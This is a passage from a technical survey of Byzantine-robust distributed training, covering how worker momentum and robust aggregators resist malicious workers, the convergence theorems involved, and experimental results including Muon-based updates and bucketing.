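2. Two honest messages differ only through noise. Their expected squared distance in one round is at most (1 − α)² times its previous value, plus 2α²σ². It therefore stays below 2σ²(α + (1 − α)^(t-1)), and the definition of a robust aggregator limits the expected squared aggregation error to cδ times this amount.

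3. If α is at least 8Lη, the deviation satisfies

   E‖e_t‖² ≤ (1 − 2α/5) · E‖e_(t-1)‖² + (α/10) · E‖∇F(x_(t-2))‖² + (α/10) · E‖m_(t-1) − m̄_(t-1)‖² + 2α²σ²/n

   The two terms with α/10 come from the server's last step, which made the older gradients more out of date.

4. Multiply the third inequality by 5η/(2α) and add it to the first. The shrinking of the old deviation now offsets the harm that the deviation does to the loss. The lag uses up half of the guaranteed progress, which leaves (η/4) · E‖∇F‖² per round.

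5. Summing over all rounds gives

   average E‖∇F‖² ≤ 4Φ/(ηT) + 10ασ² · (2/n + cδ) + 10cδσ²/(αT) + terms of order 1/T

6. The noise term is smallest when α is as small as step 3 allows, so α = 8Lη. The first and third terms then shrink as η grows, while the second grows with η. They balance when η is proportional to 1/√T, and the whole bound is then proportional to 1/√T as well.

In the noise term, 2/n comes from the noise in the honest average, and cδ comes from attackers whose messages stay within the spread of the honest ones. The term 10cδσ²/(αT) arises because each momentum starts from a single gradient, so the honest messages need about 1/α rounds to settle. The short form of the rate omits this term, although it doesn't shrink any faster than the rest. In the earlier example with the trimmed mean, 25 workers, five attackers, σ = 4, L = 1 and Φ = 10, the term has the same effect as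 raising Φ from 10 to 16.7.

### What attackers cost

Solving the rate for T shows that reaching E‖∇F‖² ≤ ε takes on the order of

σ² · (1 + cf)/(n · ε²)

rounds. Resisting f attackers therefore multiplies the number of rounds by about 1 + cf. With c = 1, that is a factor of 6 for five attackers, whatever the number of workers. But c = 1 is optimistic. The proved value for the trimmed mean with 25 workers and five attackers is c ≈ 6.7, which gives a factor of 34.

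The rate for n workers, f of them attackers, matches the rate for n/(1 + cf) honest workers. If five of 25 workers are attackers and c = 1, that is about four honest workers. Adding more workers at the same Byzantine fraction δ cannot raise this number above 1/(cδ), which is five here. With c = 6.7 the number is below one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the group will train faster than one honest worker.

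Karimireddy and colleagues believe the δ term cannot be improved, by analogy with the limit on estimating a mean from one batch of partly corrupted messages. That limit applies to a single round, and they do not prove a similar one for whole training runs with memory. It also applies only when nothing is assumed about the noise beyond its variance. The 2020 analysis of SafeguardSGD assumes that every honest gradient lies within a fixed distance of the true one, and under that assumption the number of rounds needed is proportional to δ² + 1/n instead of δ + 1/n. If five of 25 workers are attackers, that is 0.08 instead of 0.24, ignoring constants and logarithms.

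The proof sketch for centered clipping explains the difference. If all honest messages lie within a known radius ρ of a known centre, the server can clip messages to that radius without changing any honest one. Attackers can then move the average by at most about δρ, a squared error of δ²ρ². When only the variance is bounded, a few very large honest gradients can still matter to the average. Clipping them also causes error, so the guarantee weakens to order δρ².

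### The limits of the centered-clipping guarantee

The constants proved for centered clipping, δ_max = 0.1 and c = 4000, make the theorem weak. It allows at most two attackers among 25 workers, and with two attackers its bound on the number of rounds is about 8,000 times larger than with none.

The clipping radius in the proof also depends on the gradient noise, through the typical distance ρ between honest messages:

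τ² = 4(1 − δ) · (4ρ² + 4B²/3)/(√3 · δ)

Here B limits the error of the starting point. With two attackers among 25 workers and B = ρ, the radius is about 12ρ.

When no good starting point is available, the proof covers a more complicated procedure than the one people use. In that procedure, the server randomly splits the messages into two groups, makes several passes over the larger one to find a starting point, then makes one pass over the smaller one. Karimireddy and colleagues expect the simpler version to have a similar guarantee but leave the proof to future work.

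### Reaching any minority of attackers

Farhadkhani and colleagues extended the guarantee to every f below n/2 and to aggregators that do not require knowledge of σ. (Their formula for the learning rate still contains it.) Their proof tracks the quantity

V_t = E[ 2F(x_(t-1)) + ‖m̄_t − ∇F(x_(t-1))‖²/(8L) ]

Mathematicians call such a measure of progress a Lyapunov function. (The main text prints 8L² in the denominator, but the proof uses 8L, which is the version that gives both terms the same units.) With β = √(1 − 24Lη), each round satisfies

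V_(t+1) − V_t ≤ −(η/4) · E‖∇F(x_(t-1))‖² + 3η · E‖m_t − m̄_t‖² + (1 − β)²σ²/(8L(n − f))

The number 24 comes from balancing two terms in the squared deviation. As old gradients fade, the second part of V_t falls by (1 − β²)/(8L) times the squared deviation, while the deviation's harmful effects add at most 3η times the squared deviation. The two terms cancel when 1 − β² = 24Lη.

Here momentum starts from zero, which adds less to the bound than the initialization in the 2021 proof. The norms of the first messages are too small, but this adds at most ‖∇F(x_0)‖²/(8L) to V_1, apart from a small noise term. By smoothness, ‖∇F(x_0)‖²/(8L) is at most Φ/4, regardless of the noise and the number of attackers.

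After a sufficiently long run, the parameters x̂ from a randomly chosen round satisfy, up to constants,

E‖∇F(x̂)‖² ≤ √( σ²/T · (1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f)) )

where λ is the aggregator's resilience coefficient, the one that multiplies the diameter of the honest messages. The best rate belongs to minimum-diameter averaging, which finds the n − f messages with the smallest diameter and averages them. Its λ is 2f/(n − f), only twice the lower limit. Finding that group can be expensive, since 25 workers with five attackers already allow 53,130 possible groups.

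### From the diameter to the spread

Even for minimum-diameter averaging, this bound grows too fast with f. The term λ²(n − f) equals 4f²/(n − f), so five attackers multiply the number of rounds by 1 + 4f² = 101, ignoring constants. The 2021 rate grows only linearly in f. If the Byzantine fraction stays at one fifth, the bound also gets worse as workers join, because the term grows from 5 for 25 workers to 500 for 2,500.

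This growth comes from the step that replaces the squared diameter with a sum over all honest workers. Allouah and colleagues avoid it by using the honest spread. With the same choice of β and identical data, their bound is, up to constants,

E‖∇F(x̂)‖² ≤ √( σ²/T · (1/(n − f) + κ) )

Apart from λ and κ, the leading constants in the two theorems are nearly the same, so 4λ²(n − f) in the older theorem corresponds to κ in the newer one. The table compares these two quantities for 25 workers, five attackers and a model with at least 80 parameters. The required number of rounds is roughly proportional to these values.

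| Rule | 4λ²(n − f), diameter-based | κ, spread-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean | 400 | 2.7 |
| Krum | 371 | 8.0 |
| Geometric median | 331 | 7.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 2,500 | 7.1 |

The newer bound also supports a rate of σ/√(nT) for the trimmed mean when there are very few attackers, so more workers mean faster training, as in ordinary SGD. This is because the trimmed mean's κ goes to zero as workers join. The κ of the medians and Krum does not, so their guaranteed rate stays at order σ/√T. Farhadkhani and colleagues state the same σ/√(nT) rate for the trimmed mean, but their own coefficient doesn't support it for neural networks, because λ²(n − f) is 4f² for any model with more than 4(n − f) parameters, however many workers there are.

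A guarantee that holds for every f below n/2 can still be weak. With 12 attackers among 25 workers, κ is 78 for Krum, 676 for the two medians and 936 for the trimmed mean. No rule can have a κ below 12 in this setting.

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, apply the running average twice, so each worker averages its own momentum before sending a compressed update. They prove that this roughly halves the variance when α is small. But it also doubles the typical age of the gradients, and a single running average with half the α has almost the same variance and age. Their method reaches a gradient length of ε in order ε^(−4) rounds, as in the theorems above. Its main noise term contains (κ + 1)^(3/2), compared with κ for its single-momentum predecessor. When κ = 2.7, the new factor is about 7, so any theoretical advantage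 lies in shorter runs, where other terms matter.

### Steps of fixed length

With ordinary steps, attackers can increase the lag by lengthening the server's steps. The server can prevent this by dividing its output by its length, so that every step has length η:

x_t = x_(t-1) − η · m_t/‖m_t‖

Yang, Shi and Li (2023), in *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved the first convergence theorem for this version with worker momentum. The lag is now at most Lη/α, whatever the attackers send. Smoothness gives a simple condition for progress:

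F(x_t) ≤ F(x_(t-1)) − η · ‖∇F(x_(t-1))‖ + 2η · ‖m_t − ∇F(x_(t-1))‖ + Lη²/2

The loss therefore falls if the gradient is more than twice as long as the total error in m_t and the step is short enough. Yang and colleagues use a slightly more general inequality and obtain

average E‖∇F‖ ≤ 2Φ/(ηT) + 10Lη/α + 9σ · (√(2cδ) + 1/√(n − f)) · (√α + 1/(αT))

With α proportional to T^(−1/2) and η proportional to T^(−3/4), the bound on the length of the gradient falls as T^(−1/4). This matches the rate of a 1/√T bound on the squared length, since under either bound, halving the guaranteed length takes 16 times as many rounds. Because steps of fixed length don't get shorter near a stationary point, η has to be small from the start.

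Fixed steps also help with losses that have no single smoothness constant. The gradient of F(x) = x⁴ is 4x³, which changes faster and faster as x grows, so no L works everywhere. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, let the limit on this change grow with the gradient. For a twice-differentiable loss with a single parameter, the condition is

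|F″(x)| ≤ L_0 + L_1 · |F′(x)|

For x⁴, the values L_0 = 16 and L_1 = 1 are enough, because 12x² never exceeds 16 + 4|x|³. Ordinary gradient steps can overshoot badly where such a function is steep, but a step of fixed length moves the parameters by at most η.

Under this assumption, Bolatov and colleagues also prove a rate of T^(−1/4), with a floor that disappears when all honest workers have the same data. They set α to about 1/√T. The two noise terms in their bound are 2σ√α/√(n − f) and 4κ₁σ√α, where κ₁ is similar to κ but is defined with distances instead of squared distances. They outline, without a full proof, how to extend the result to heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance.

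### Muon-type updates

Muon is an optimiser for the weight matrices of neural networks. It treats a matrix as a combination of perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets every non-zero strength to 1. For example, if the momentum has singular values 3 and 0.1, Muon sets both to 1, whereas dividing the momentum by its length gives about 1 and 0.03, so the second direction barely matters.

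*Byzantine-Robust Muon* applies this to the output of a robust aggregator. Its theorem covers a whole family of updates, including steps of fixed Euclidean length. For identical data, it gives

average E‖∇F‖_* ≤ Φ/(ηT) + Lη · (1/2 + 2(1 − α)/α) + 2A + 2cδP + a term of order 1/(αT)

For Muon, ‖∇F‖_* is the sum of the gradient's singular values, and L measures smoothness on the matching scale. A limits the noise in the honest average and P the noise in the difference between two honest messages:

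A = qσ · √( α/((2 − α)(n − f)) )  and  P = qσ · √( 2α/(2 − α) )

The factor q converts ordinary lengths to the new scale. For a single matrix, it is the square root of the smaller dimension, so it is 32 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. Worker momentum multiplies the variance by α/(2 − α), which equals (1 − β)/(1 + β), so for small α both noise terms shrink in proportion to √α. With 20 honest workers and q = 1, A is 0.051σ and P is 0.32σ at β = 0.9, and they fall to 0.016σ and 0.10σ at β = 0.99.

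In this theorem, cδ has a different meaning because the aggregator's guarantee uses plain distances. In the worst case cδ is at least 1/2, even with one attacker among thousands of workers. Suppose one of 25 workers sends 1 and the others send 0. If the worker that sent 1 is Byzantine, the honest workers all agree, so the server must return 0. If the Byzantine worker is one of the others, the server still returns 0, but the honest average is 1/24. This error is half the average distance between two honest messages, which is 1/12. The ratio is one half for any number of workers.

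With squared distances, the ratio in the same example is 1/48, and it falls as more workers join. The paper therefore proves separate guarantees for aggregators that satisfy a squared-distance bound. Bolatov and colleagues' κ₁ has the same weakness as cδ, since it must be at least 0.52 in this example.

In practice, Muon approximates the equalised matrix with a few steps of an iterative method called Newton–Schulz. If the resulting direction is off by at most a fraction ν, the theorem still holds, but its noise terms are divided by 1 − ν, so an error of 30% raises them by about 43%. The paper notes that the five Newton–Schulz steps in its experiments do not by themselves guarantee a small ν.

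### What the theorems leave out

None of these theorems has small constants. The table shows how many rounds it takes for each theorem's bound on the average squared gradient to fall to 1 in the example with the trimmed mean, 25 workers, σ = 4, L = 1 and Φ = 10. Smoothness alone limits the initial squared gradient to 20.

| Theorem | Attackers | Rounds required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karimireddy and colleagues | 0 | 16,000 |
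| Karimireddy and colleagues | 5 | 480,000 |
| Allouah and colleagues | 5 | 27 million |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues | 5 | 3.5 to 4 billion |

The last three rows describe almost the same algorithm, so the differences between them come mostly from the proofs. The 2021 theorem does best here because it can use the trimmed mean's newer coefficient instead of c = 4000. (For a corrected form of momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a faster rate of T^(−2/3), under stronger smoothness assumptions.)

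The theorems for non-convex losses bound the average gradient over the run, the gradient in a random round, or the smallest expected gradient in any round. They don't cover the model from the last round, which is the one people normally keep. The server cannot pick the best round because it never sees the true gradients. If it picks a round at random, there is at most a 10% chance that the squared gradient exceeds ten times the bound on its average. Allouah and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that holds with certainty in the long run, but leave that question open.

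*Byzantine-Robust Muon* bounds the excess loss in the last round, but only for star-convex losses. A loss is star-convex if, along the straight line from any point to the minimum, it never exceeds the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. Training losses of neural networks need not have this property. With weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly in every round, the bound falls exponentially to a level set by the step length and the remaining noise.

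The theorems don't rule out convergence to a saddle point either, and Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm could in theory get stuck at one. They leave open whether worker momentum can escape saddle points, as SafeguardSGD does, when only the variance of the noise is bounded.

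## What have experiments shown?

In three studies from 2020 to 2022, worker momentum helped almost every robust aggregator withstand attacks, and some combinations trained nearly as well as they would have without attackers. But in a 2026 study with larger models, ordinary SGD performed best under attack when it used no momentum.

### Moving momentum from the server to the workers

El-Mhamdi and colleagues compared computing momentum at the workers with computing it at the server. They trained a small network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST with 51 workers, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) with 25 workers. About a quarter of the workers were Byzantine in some runs and nearly half in others. The Byzantine workers used either *A Little Is Enough* with z = 1.5 or inner-product manipulation with γ = 0.1.

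The server used Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median or Bulyan. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f − 2 messages and then, for each parameter, averages the selected values closest to their median. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so only the runs with fewer attackers used it. Every combination ran at two learning rates, which gave 80 setups with attackers and eight without. Each setup ran with five random seeds, for a total of 440 runs.

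The momentum coefficient was 0.9 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10, whether momentum was computed at the workers or at the server. The two versions would take identical steps if the server simply averaged the workers' vectors, so any difference in accuracy comes from applying momentum before or after robust aggregation.

| Dataset and attackers | Attack | Effect of moving momentum to the workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
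| MNIST, 12 of 51 | *A Little Is Enough* | The loss of accuracy falls from about 15 points to 1 with Bulyan |
| MNIST, 24 of 51 | *A Little Is Enough* | About 5 points higher |
| MNIST, 24 of 51 | Inner-product manipulation | 15 to 25 points higher with the median; Krum only avoids total collapse |
| CIFAR-10, 5 of 25 | *A Little Is Enough* | Up to 50 points higher with the median |
| CIFAR-10, 11 of 25 | Inner-product manipulation | Clearly higher with the median, no gain with Krum |

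Inner-product manipulation did little harm when only a quarter of the workers were Byzantine, so momentum had little damage to reduce. A lower learning rate also weakened the *A Little Is Enough* attack on MNIST with 24 attackers, whether momentum was applied at the workers or at the server.

Krum probably fails against a near-majority of attackers because they all send the same message. With 24 attackers among 51 workers, 23 of a Byzantine message's 25 nearest neighbours are exact copies at distance zero, whereas an honest message's sum includes 25 non-zero distances. Momentum shortens those distances, but it has to shorten them a great deal before the honest messages have the smaller sums and are selected. Otherwise, the 24 Byzantine messages make up nearly all of the 25 that this version of Krum averages.

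### The variance condition that almost never held

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also measured the variance-norm ratio throughout training, because the older proofs for Krum and the median require it to be low. In 394 of the 400 runs with attackers, Krum's condition did not hold in any round. In the other six, all on CIFAR-10, neither Krum's condition nor the median's held for more than four of the 3,000 rounds. The ratio was often 10 to 100 times too high. Half of the 400 runs used worker momentum, so momentum raised accuracy without lowering the ratio enough for the proofs to apply.

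This is less surprising given that the conditions are sufficient and very strict. For 24 attackers among 51 workers, Krum's formula requires a ratio below about 1/31,000. Momentum with β = 0.9 lowers the ratio by at most a factor of 19, when the gradient is steady. A run could get the full reduction and still have a ratio far above the limit.

The result rules out the explanation that momentum works by making the old guarantees apply. It fits better with a gradual effect, in which the honest messages move closer together and leave attackers less room to do harm, whether or not any threshold is crossed. The measurements partly agree with this. Before training approached convergence, the ratio was lower with worker momentum, and a lower learning rate reduced it further.

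But the ratio is a poor measure of whether a defence is working. It dropped to low values when an attack ruined the model, whereas in a successful run it should grow as the gradient shrinks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recorded accuracy and the ratio but not the aggregation error, so their experiments support the gradual explanation only indirectly.

### Comparing values of β

To test the effect of momentum itself, Karimireddy and colleagues compared β = 0 (no momentum) with β = 0.9 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10, using 25 workers and a deeper network, ResNet-20. They used small mini-batches of 32 images, which make it easier to hide attacks in noise. The attackers used the same two time-coupled attacks, reversed their gradients, or trained on wrong labels.

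Without momentum, all five aggregators, including centered clipping, lost much accuracy under the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate with every aggregator, and the gains were largest against the two time-coupled attacks. The higher β added stability. Centered clipping did best in almost all cases, and against those two attacks it performed almost as well as training without attackers.

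The evidence is weaker than this summary suggests. The experiments used only two random seeds, and the paper plots the accuracies as curves, so small differences are hard to judge. The experiments also used a learning rate of 0.1 (cut to 0.01 for the last quarter of training) for all three values of β, although the paper's theorem calls for smaller steps at higher β.

The number of attackers is also unclear. The main text gives eleven for inner-product manipulation and five for the other attacks, while the appendix gives eleven for all of them. The stated strength of *A Little Is Enough*, z ≈ 1.06, matches the paper's formula for eleven attackers; five would give about 0.25. Centered clipping's proved guarantee does not apply with either number, so it cannot explain the method's good results here.

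### Is either half of the defence enough alone?

Farhadkhani and colleagues ran a much larger grid of experiments, covering three image datasets, eight aggregators, four attacks, up to five different attacker counts, and six values of β from 0 to 0.999. They ran each setup with five seeds, for a total of 7,560 runs. Six of the eight aggregators had a proved resilience coefficient λ. The other two were centered clipping and comparative gradient elimination, which drops the f longest messages and averages the rest.

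With momentum β = 0.99 and five attackers, the six aggregation rules covered by the proofs reached accuracies similar to those of training without attackers, under every attack tested. The experiments used 15 workers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images) and 25 on CIFAR-10. Without momentum, the same rules could do badly, particularly against *A Little Is Enough*.

With seven attackers among 15 workers, the largest possible minority, training required β = 0.999 and more rounds. This fits the theory, in which a larger Byzantine share requires a smaller α and shorter steps.

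The evidence that momentum is not enough by itself comes from comparative gradient elimination, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 was equally bad with β = 0 and β = 0.99. An attacker can pass this filter by sending a short message, however closely the honest workers agree. Farhadkhani and colleagues did not test momentum under attack with no filter at all, since they used plain averaging only in runs without attackers.

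Centered clipping performed inconsistently. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0 to 0.99 protected it against *A Little Is Enough* but made it much worse against flipped labels (0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8, and so on). On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it did well against all four attacks with β = 0.9. In the ResNet-20 experiments, by contrast, centered clipping was the best rule and a higher β helped. Those experiments used different networks, learning rates and treatment of the clipping radius, and Farhadkhani and colleagues call the effect of momentum on this rule an open question.

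### The classic method and Muon

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* is a more recent test of the same basic design and reports numerical accuracies. Most of its image experiments run for 500 rounds with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and use worker momentum with α = 0.1 (β = 0.9). The server randomly pairs the workers' messages, averages each pair, and takes an approximate geometric median of the averages. The models are ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, and ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer with 5 million.

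Unlike the earlier studies, this one uses larger mini-batches of 128 images and gives each honest worker a very uneven mix of the ten classes. Part of the disagreement among honest workers therefore comes from their data.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy for ResNet-18, averaged over the ten classes and five seeds. The SGD version is essentially the classic method, which combines worker momentum with robust aggregation. The Muon version differs only in how the server turns the aggregated momentum into a step. The mimic attackers all copy the same honest worker. The adaptive attackers shift the honest workers' average against the sign of the gradient in every parameter, by about 0.45 of the honest workers' standard deviation.

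| Condition | SGD | Muon | 
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attackers | 39.8% | 88.0% |
| Reversed average | 29.2% | 78.4% |
| Inner-product manipulation, γ = 0.1 | 32.9% | 83.9% |
| Mimic | 29.7% | 84.3% |
| Adaptive | 25.1% | 74.0% |

Muon is far ahead in every row, but it already leads by 48 points without attackers. Muon loses 14.0 points under the adaptive attack and SGD loses 14.7, so most of the difference under attack reflects how well each method trains in 500 rounds. Even on MNIST without attackers, SGD reached only 86.4% while Muon reached 99.0%, which suggests that the SGD runs were far from converged.

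A separate experiment removes most of this head start by beginning with ResNet-18 models already trained with Muon. Training continues for 200 rounds, either with Muon or with steps that rescale each weight matrix to a standard length. Without attackers, the two methods reach 91.4% and 90.8%. They fall to 83.7% and 82.3% under a stronger version of the adaptive attack, with a shift of about 13 standard deviations, and to 85.0% and 82.4% when attackers send −5 times the honest average. Muon loses 0.8 points less than the other method under the first attack and 1.9 points less under the second, but only the second difference is clearly larger than chance variation. Muon's geometry may add some robustness, but much less than the first table suggests.

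Average accuracy also hides serious failures on individual classes. Under the adaptive attack, Muon's accuracy on its worst class was 25.1%, down from 72.4% without attackers. SGD's worst-class accuracy was zero under every attack, so each SGD model had at least one class it practically never recognised.

### When less momentum worked better

In its appendix's ResNet-18 experiments, *Byzantine-Robust Muon* varies only the momentum. Some runs at β = 0.9 are repeats, so a few values differ slightly from those in the previous table.

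| Method and condition | β = 0.97 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.7 | No momentum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, no attackers | 17.8% | 39.8% | 50.6% | 47.1% |
| SGD, inner-product manipulation | 16.4% | 31.8% | 42.5% | 43.7% |
| SGD, adaptive | 15.1% | 24.8% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Muon, no attackers | 78.3% | 88.0% | 88.2% | 75.5% |
| Muon, inner-product manipulation | 63.9% | 83.3% | 85.6% | 74.9% |
| Muon, adaptive | 51.0% | 74.0% | 82.7% | 73.4% |

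Muon reaches its highest accuracy at β = 0.7 in all three conditions, while SGD under attack does best without momentum. The adaptive attack also does less damage without momentum. It lowers accuracy by 6 points for SGD and 2 for Muon when workers send raw gradients, but by about 15 and 14 points at β = 0.9. If gradient noise were the main source of disagreement among workers, the variance calculation would imply the opposite.

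The learning rates probably explain part of this. They stayed the same for every β, whereas the theory requires α and η to shrink together. At β = 0.97, SGD reaches only 17.8% even without attackers, so the lag or overshooting must already be severe. Smaller learning rates would probably also require more than 500 rounds. The sweep shows the effect of raising β alone, which is a realistic mistake, but it does not compare well-tuned settings.

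The uneven data may matter just as much. Larger mini-batches reduce the noise, so a larger share of the remaining spread comes from differences between the workers' datasets. Attackers can hide in those differences at any β. Momentum would then cause its full lag but provide only part of its usual benefit. The sweep includes no runs with a retuned learning rate or evenly divided data, so it can't separate the two causes.

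### When plain averaging did better

In the same study, a plain average of the paired messages matched or beat the geometric median, a robust aggregator, in all twelve comparisons under the milder attacks. When attackers sent the reversed honest average, Muon reached 88.3% with plain averaging, 78.4% with the geometric median, 69.6% with centered clipping, 28.0% with the coordinate-wise median and 25.8% with Krum.

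If the average of twenty honest messages is m̄ and five attackers each send −m̄, the average of all 25 messages is (20 − 5)/25 = 0.6 times m̄. Muon's update doesn't depend on the length of this vector, so the attack does it almost no harm. The robust rules discard or distort honest messages, which does more harm than such a weak attack. Krum reached only 54.9% even without an attack.

Stronger attacks reverse the ranking of plain averaging and the geometric median. Five copies of −5m̄ turn the plain average into −0.2 times m̄, which points in the wrong direction. In the hardest test, attackers ran four candidate messages through the server's geometric-median rule each round and sent the one whose output agreed least with the honest average. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with plain averaging, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric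 median.

The honest workers used momentum in both cases, so this comparison tests momentum without a robust rule more directly than comparative gradient elimination did. Momentum alone failed completely. Momentum with a robust rule retained some accuracy but lost more than half of it.

The timing of an attack also seems to matter. When the stronger adaptive attack, with a shift of about 13 standard deviations, ran from the first round, Muon ended at 30.4%, compared with 83.7% when training continued from a good model. The two experiments differed in learning rate and number of rounds, but the gap is large enough to suggest that early training is much more vulnerable. On ViT-Tiny, the same attack from the first round reduced Muon from 66.5% to 25.3%.

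### A small language model

*Byzantine-Robust Muon* also tests a language model with 38 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Seven honest workers and two attackers trained it for 1,200 rounds. The measure is perplexity per byte, where 1 means perfect prediction and 256 means guessing uniformly among all byte values.

| Method | No attack | Adaptive, weak | Adaptive, strong | −5 times the average |
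| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGD | 5.04 | 6.68 | 7.03 | 8.04 |
| Muon | 1.88 | 1.92 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

These attacks barely affected Muon but made SGD considerably worse. However, SGD was again a weak baseline, because its best learning rate was the largest one tested and a larger one might have improved it. The attackers were also outnumbered seven to two, and the experiment did not include the attacker that tries several messages before choosing one.

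### Limits of the experimental record

The largest of these models is about 1,900 times smaller than the 72-billion-parameter model in *Covenant-72B*. None of the four studies tests momentum and robust aggregation at that scale, where a training run is too expensive to repeat with several attacks and seeds.

The workers were simulated as well. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* ran each image experiment on a single graphics card, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues could reproduce their whole study on two cards in about a day. Simulation makes it easy to repeat an attack exactly, but it leaves out machines that join late, lose their momentum after a crash or fail only occasionally.

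The most serious limitation is the choice of attackers. Most followed a fixed formula, and even the one that queried the server chose from only four messages and considered only the current round. None planned a sequence of messages to exploit the honest workers' momentum. The defences' accuracy against the worst possible attacker would therefore be at most what was reported, and could be lower.

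## What happens when honest workers hold different data?

Worker momentum reduces the disagreement caused by random mini-batches, but not the disagreement caused by differences in honest workers' data. A hospital that treats mostly children computes different gradients from one that treats mostly elderly patients, however many examples each uses. Because this difference persists, attackers can pass off harmful gradients as honest ones throughout training.

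### Noise and heterogeneity

Let F_i be the loss on honest worker i's data. Training now aims to minimise F, the average of the honest workers' losses. Heterogeneity is the mean squared difference between their true gradients and the gradient of F, and most proofs assume that a constant ζ² bounds it everywhere:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇F_i(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ ζ², summed over the honest workers

An honest gradient is then the shared gradient ∇F, plus an offset due to the worker's data, plus noise. Momentum shrinks the noise but passes a steady offset through unchanged. Once it has settled, the honest spread is therefore about

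σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β) + ζ²

The table shows both parts for σ² = 16 and ζ² = 1.

| | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 16 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Heterogeneity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest spread | 17 | 1.84 | 1.08 |

Offsets that change direction as the parameters move can partly cancel in the average, but nothing guarantees this. Allouah and colleagues prove a bound with the same two parts, each about three times as large.

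A high β is less worthwhile when honest workers hold different data. Here noise and heterogeneity contribute equally to the spread at β ≈ 0.88. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the spread by only 41%, compared with about 90% for identical data, while the lag grows just as much in both cases.

The spread that remains among honest workers is enough to stall training. Suppose their offsets are normally distributed and five of the 25 workers are attackers that send very low values. Even if momentum removes all the noise, the median then falls, on average, at least 0.32 standard deviations below the honest workers' mean. Once the true gradient is smaller than that, the attackers can cancel it.

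### A floor for every algorithm

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid an error floor of this kind. For any algorithm, there are honest workers' losses with heterogeneity at most ζ² for which E‖∇F(x̂)‖² is at least of order δζ², even with more rounds or exact gradients.

The reason is that a Byzantine worker can act exactly like an honest worker with unusual data. Allouah and colleagues prove the bound with two cases that look the same to the server. Suppose five of 25 workers are Byzantine. Twenty workers send gradients of x²/2, whose minimum is at 0, and five send gradients of (x − 4)²/2, whose minimum is at 4.

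- If the five unusual workers are Byzantine, the honest workers all agree, and F has its minimum at 0.
- If five of the other 20 are Byzantine, the honest workers are the remaining 15 and the five unusual ones. F then has its minimum at 1, and ζ² = 3.

The server must return the same answer x̂ in both cases. The gradient of F at x̂ is x̂ in one case and x̂ − 1 in the other, so the larger of the two squared gradients is smallest at x̂ = 0.5, where both are 0.25. In general, this proof gives a lower bound of ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · ζ² on the worst-case squared gradient.

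Unlike the floor that gradient noise creates for permutation-invariant algorithms, this one remains even if the server records every worker's messages, because each worker sends the same messages in both cases. The bound therefore also applies to other methods that use past messages, such as the error correction that *Byzantine-Robust Muon* attributes to a 2026 paper by Islamov and colleagues.

### The mimic attack

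Karimireddy and colleagues turned this ambiguity into an attack in which all Byzantine workers copy one honest worker in every round. The server cannot reject the copies for their content without also rejecting the original. (It could look for exact duplicates, but attackers could add a little noise to each copy.)

Suppose that, because of their data, ten honest workers always send −1 and ten always send +1. Five attackers copy a worker that sends +1. The median and Krum return +1 in every round, although the honest average is 0. Momentum changes nothing because each worker's messages are already constant. The plain average is closer to the honest average, at 0.2.

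The attackers watch the honest messages for about one pass through the data to choose which worker to copy. They find the direction in which these messages vary most and pick the worker whose messages lie furthest along it.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with five attackers among 25 workers and no momentum. In one version, they sorted the images by digit before dividing them up, so each honest worker had images of only one or two digits. The last column of the table shows the results with bucketing added, a defence described below.

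| Rule | Identical data | Sorted data | Sorted data with bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

With sorted data, every robust rule did worse than plain averaging. Some of this loss occurs without attackers. In a separate test with sorted data, unequal numbers of each digit and only honest workers, Krum and the two medians reached between 80% and 90% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for averaging. Larger mini-batches fix the similar failure on shuffled data, but not this one.

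Centered clipping performed well, but its radius has to be chosen carefully. With raw-sum momentum, Karimireddy and colleagues usually got better results by multiplying the radius by 1/(1 − β) than by 1/√(1 − β), probably because steady offsets grow by the full factor 1/(1 − β) in a raw sum, while noise grows more slowly. At β = 0.99, however, the larger radius failed against attackers who trained on flipped labels.

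### Bucketing

Two methods reduce the remaining spread by mixing messages before they reach the robust aggregator. In bucketing, the server randomly divides the messages into new groups of s each round, averages each group and passes the averages to the aggregator.

In the mimic example, buckets of two divide the 25 messages into 12 pairs, with one message left over. About half the pairs combine a +1 with a −1 and average to 0. The median of the 13 results is then 0, the correct answer, in about 98% of rounds.

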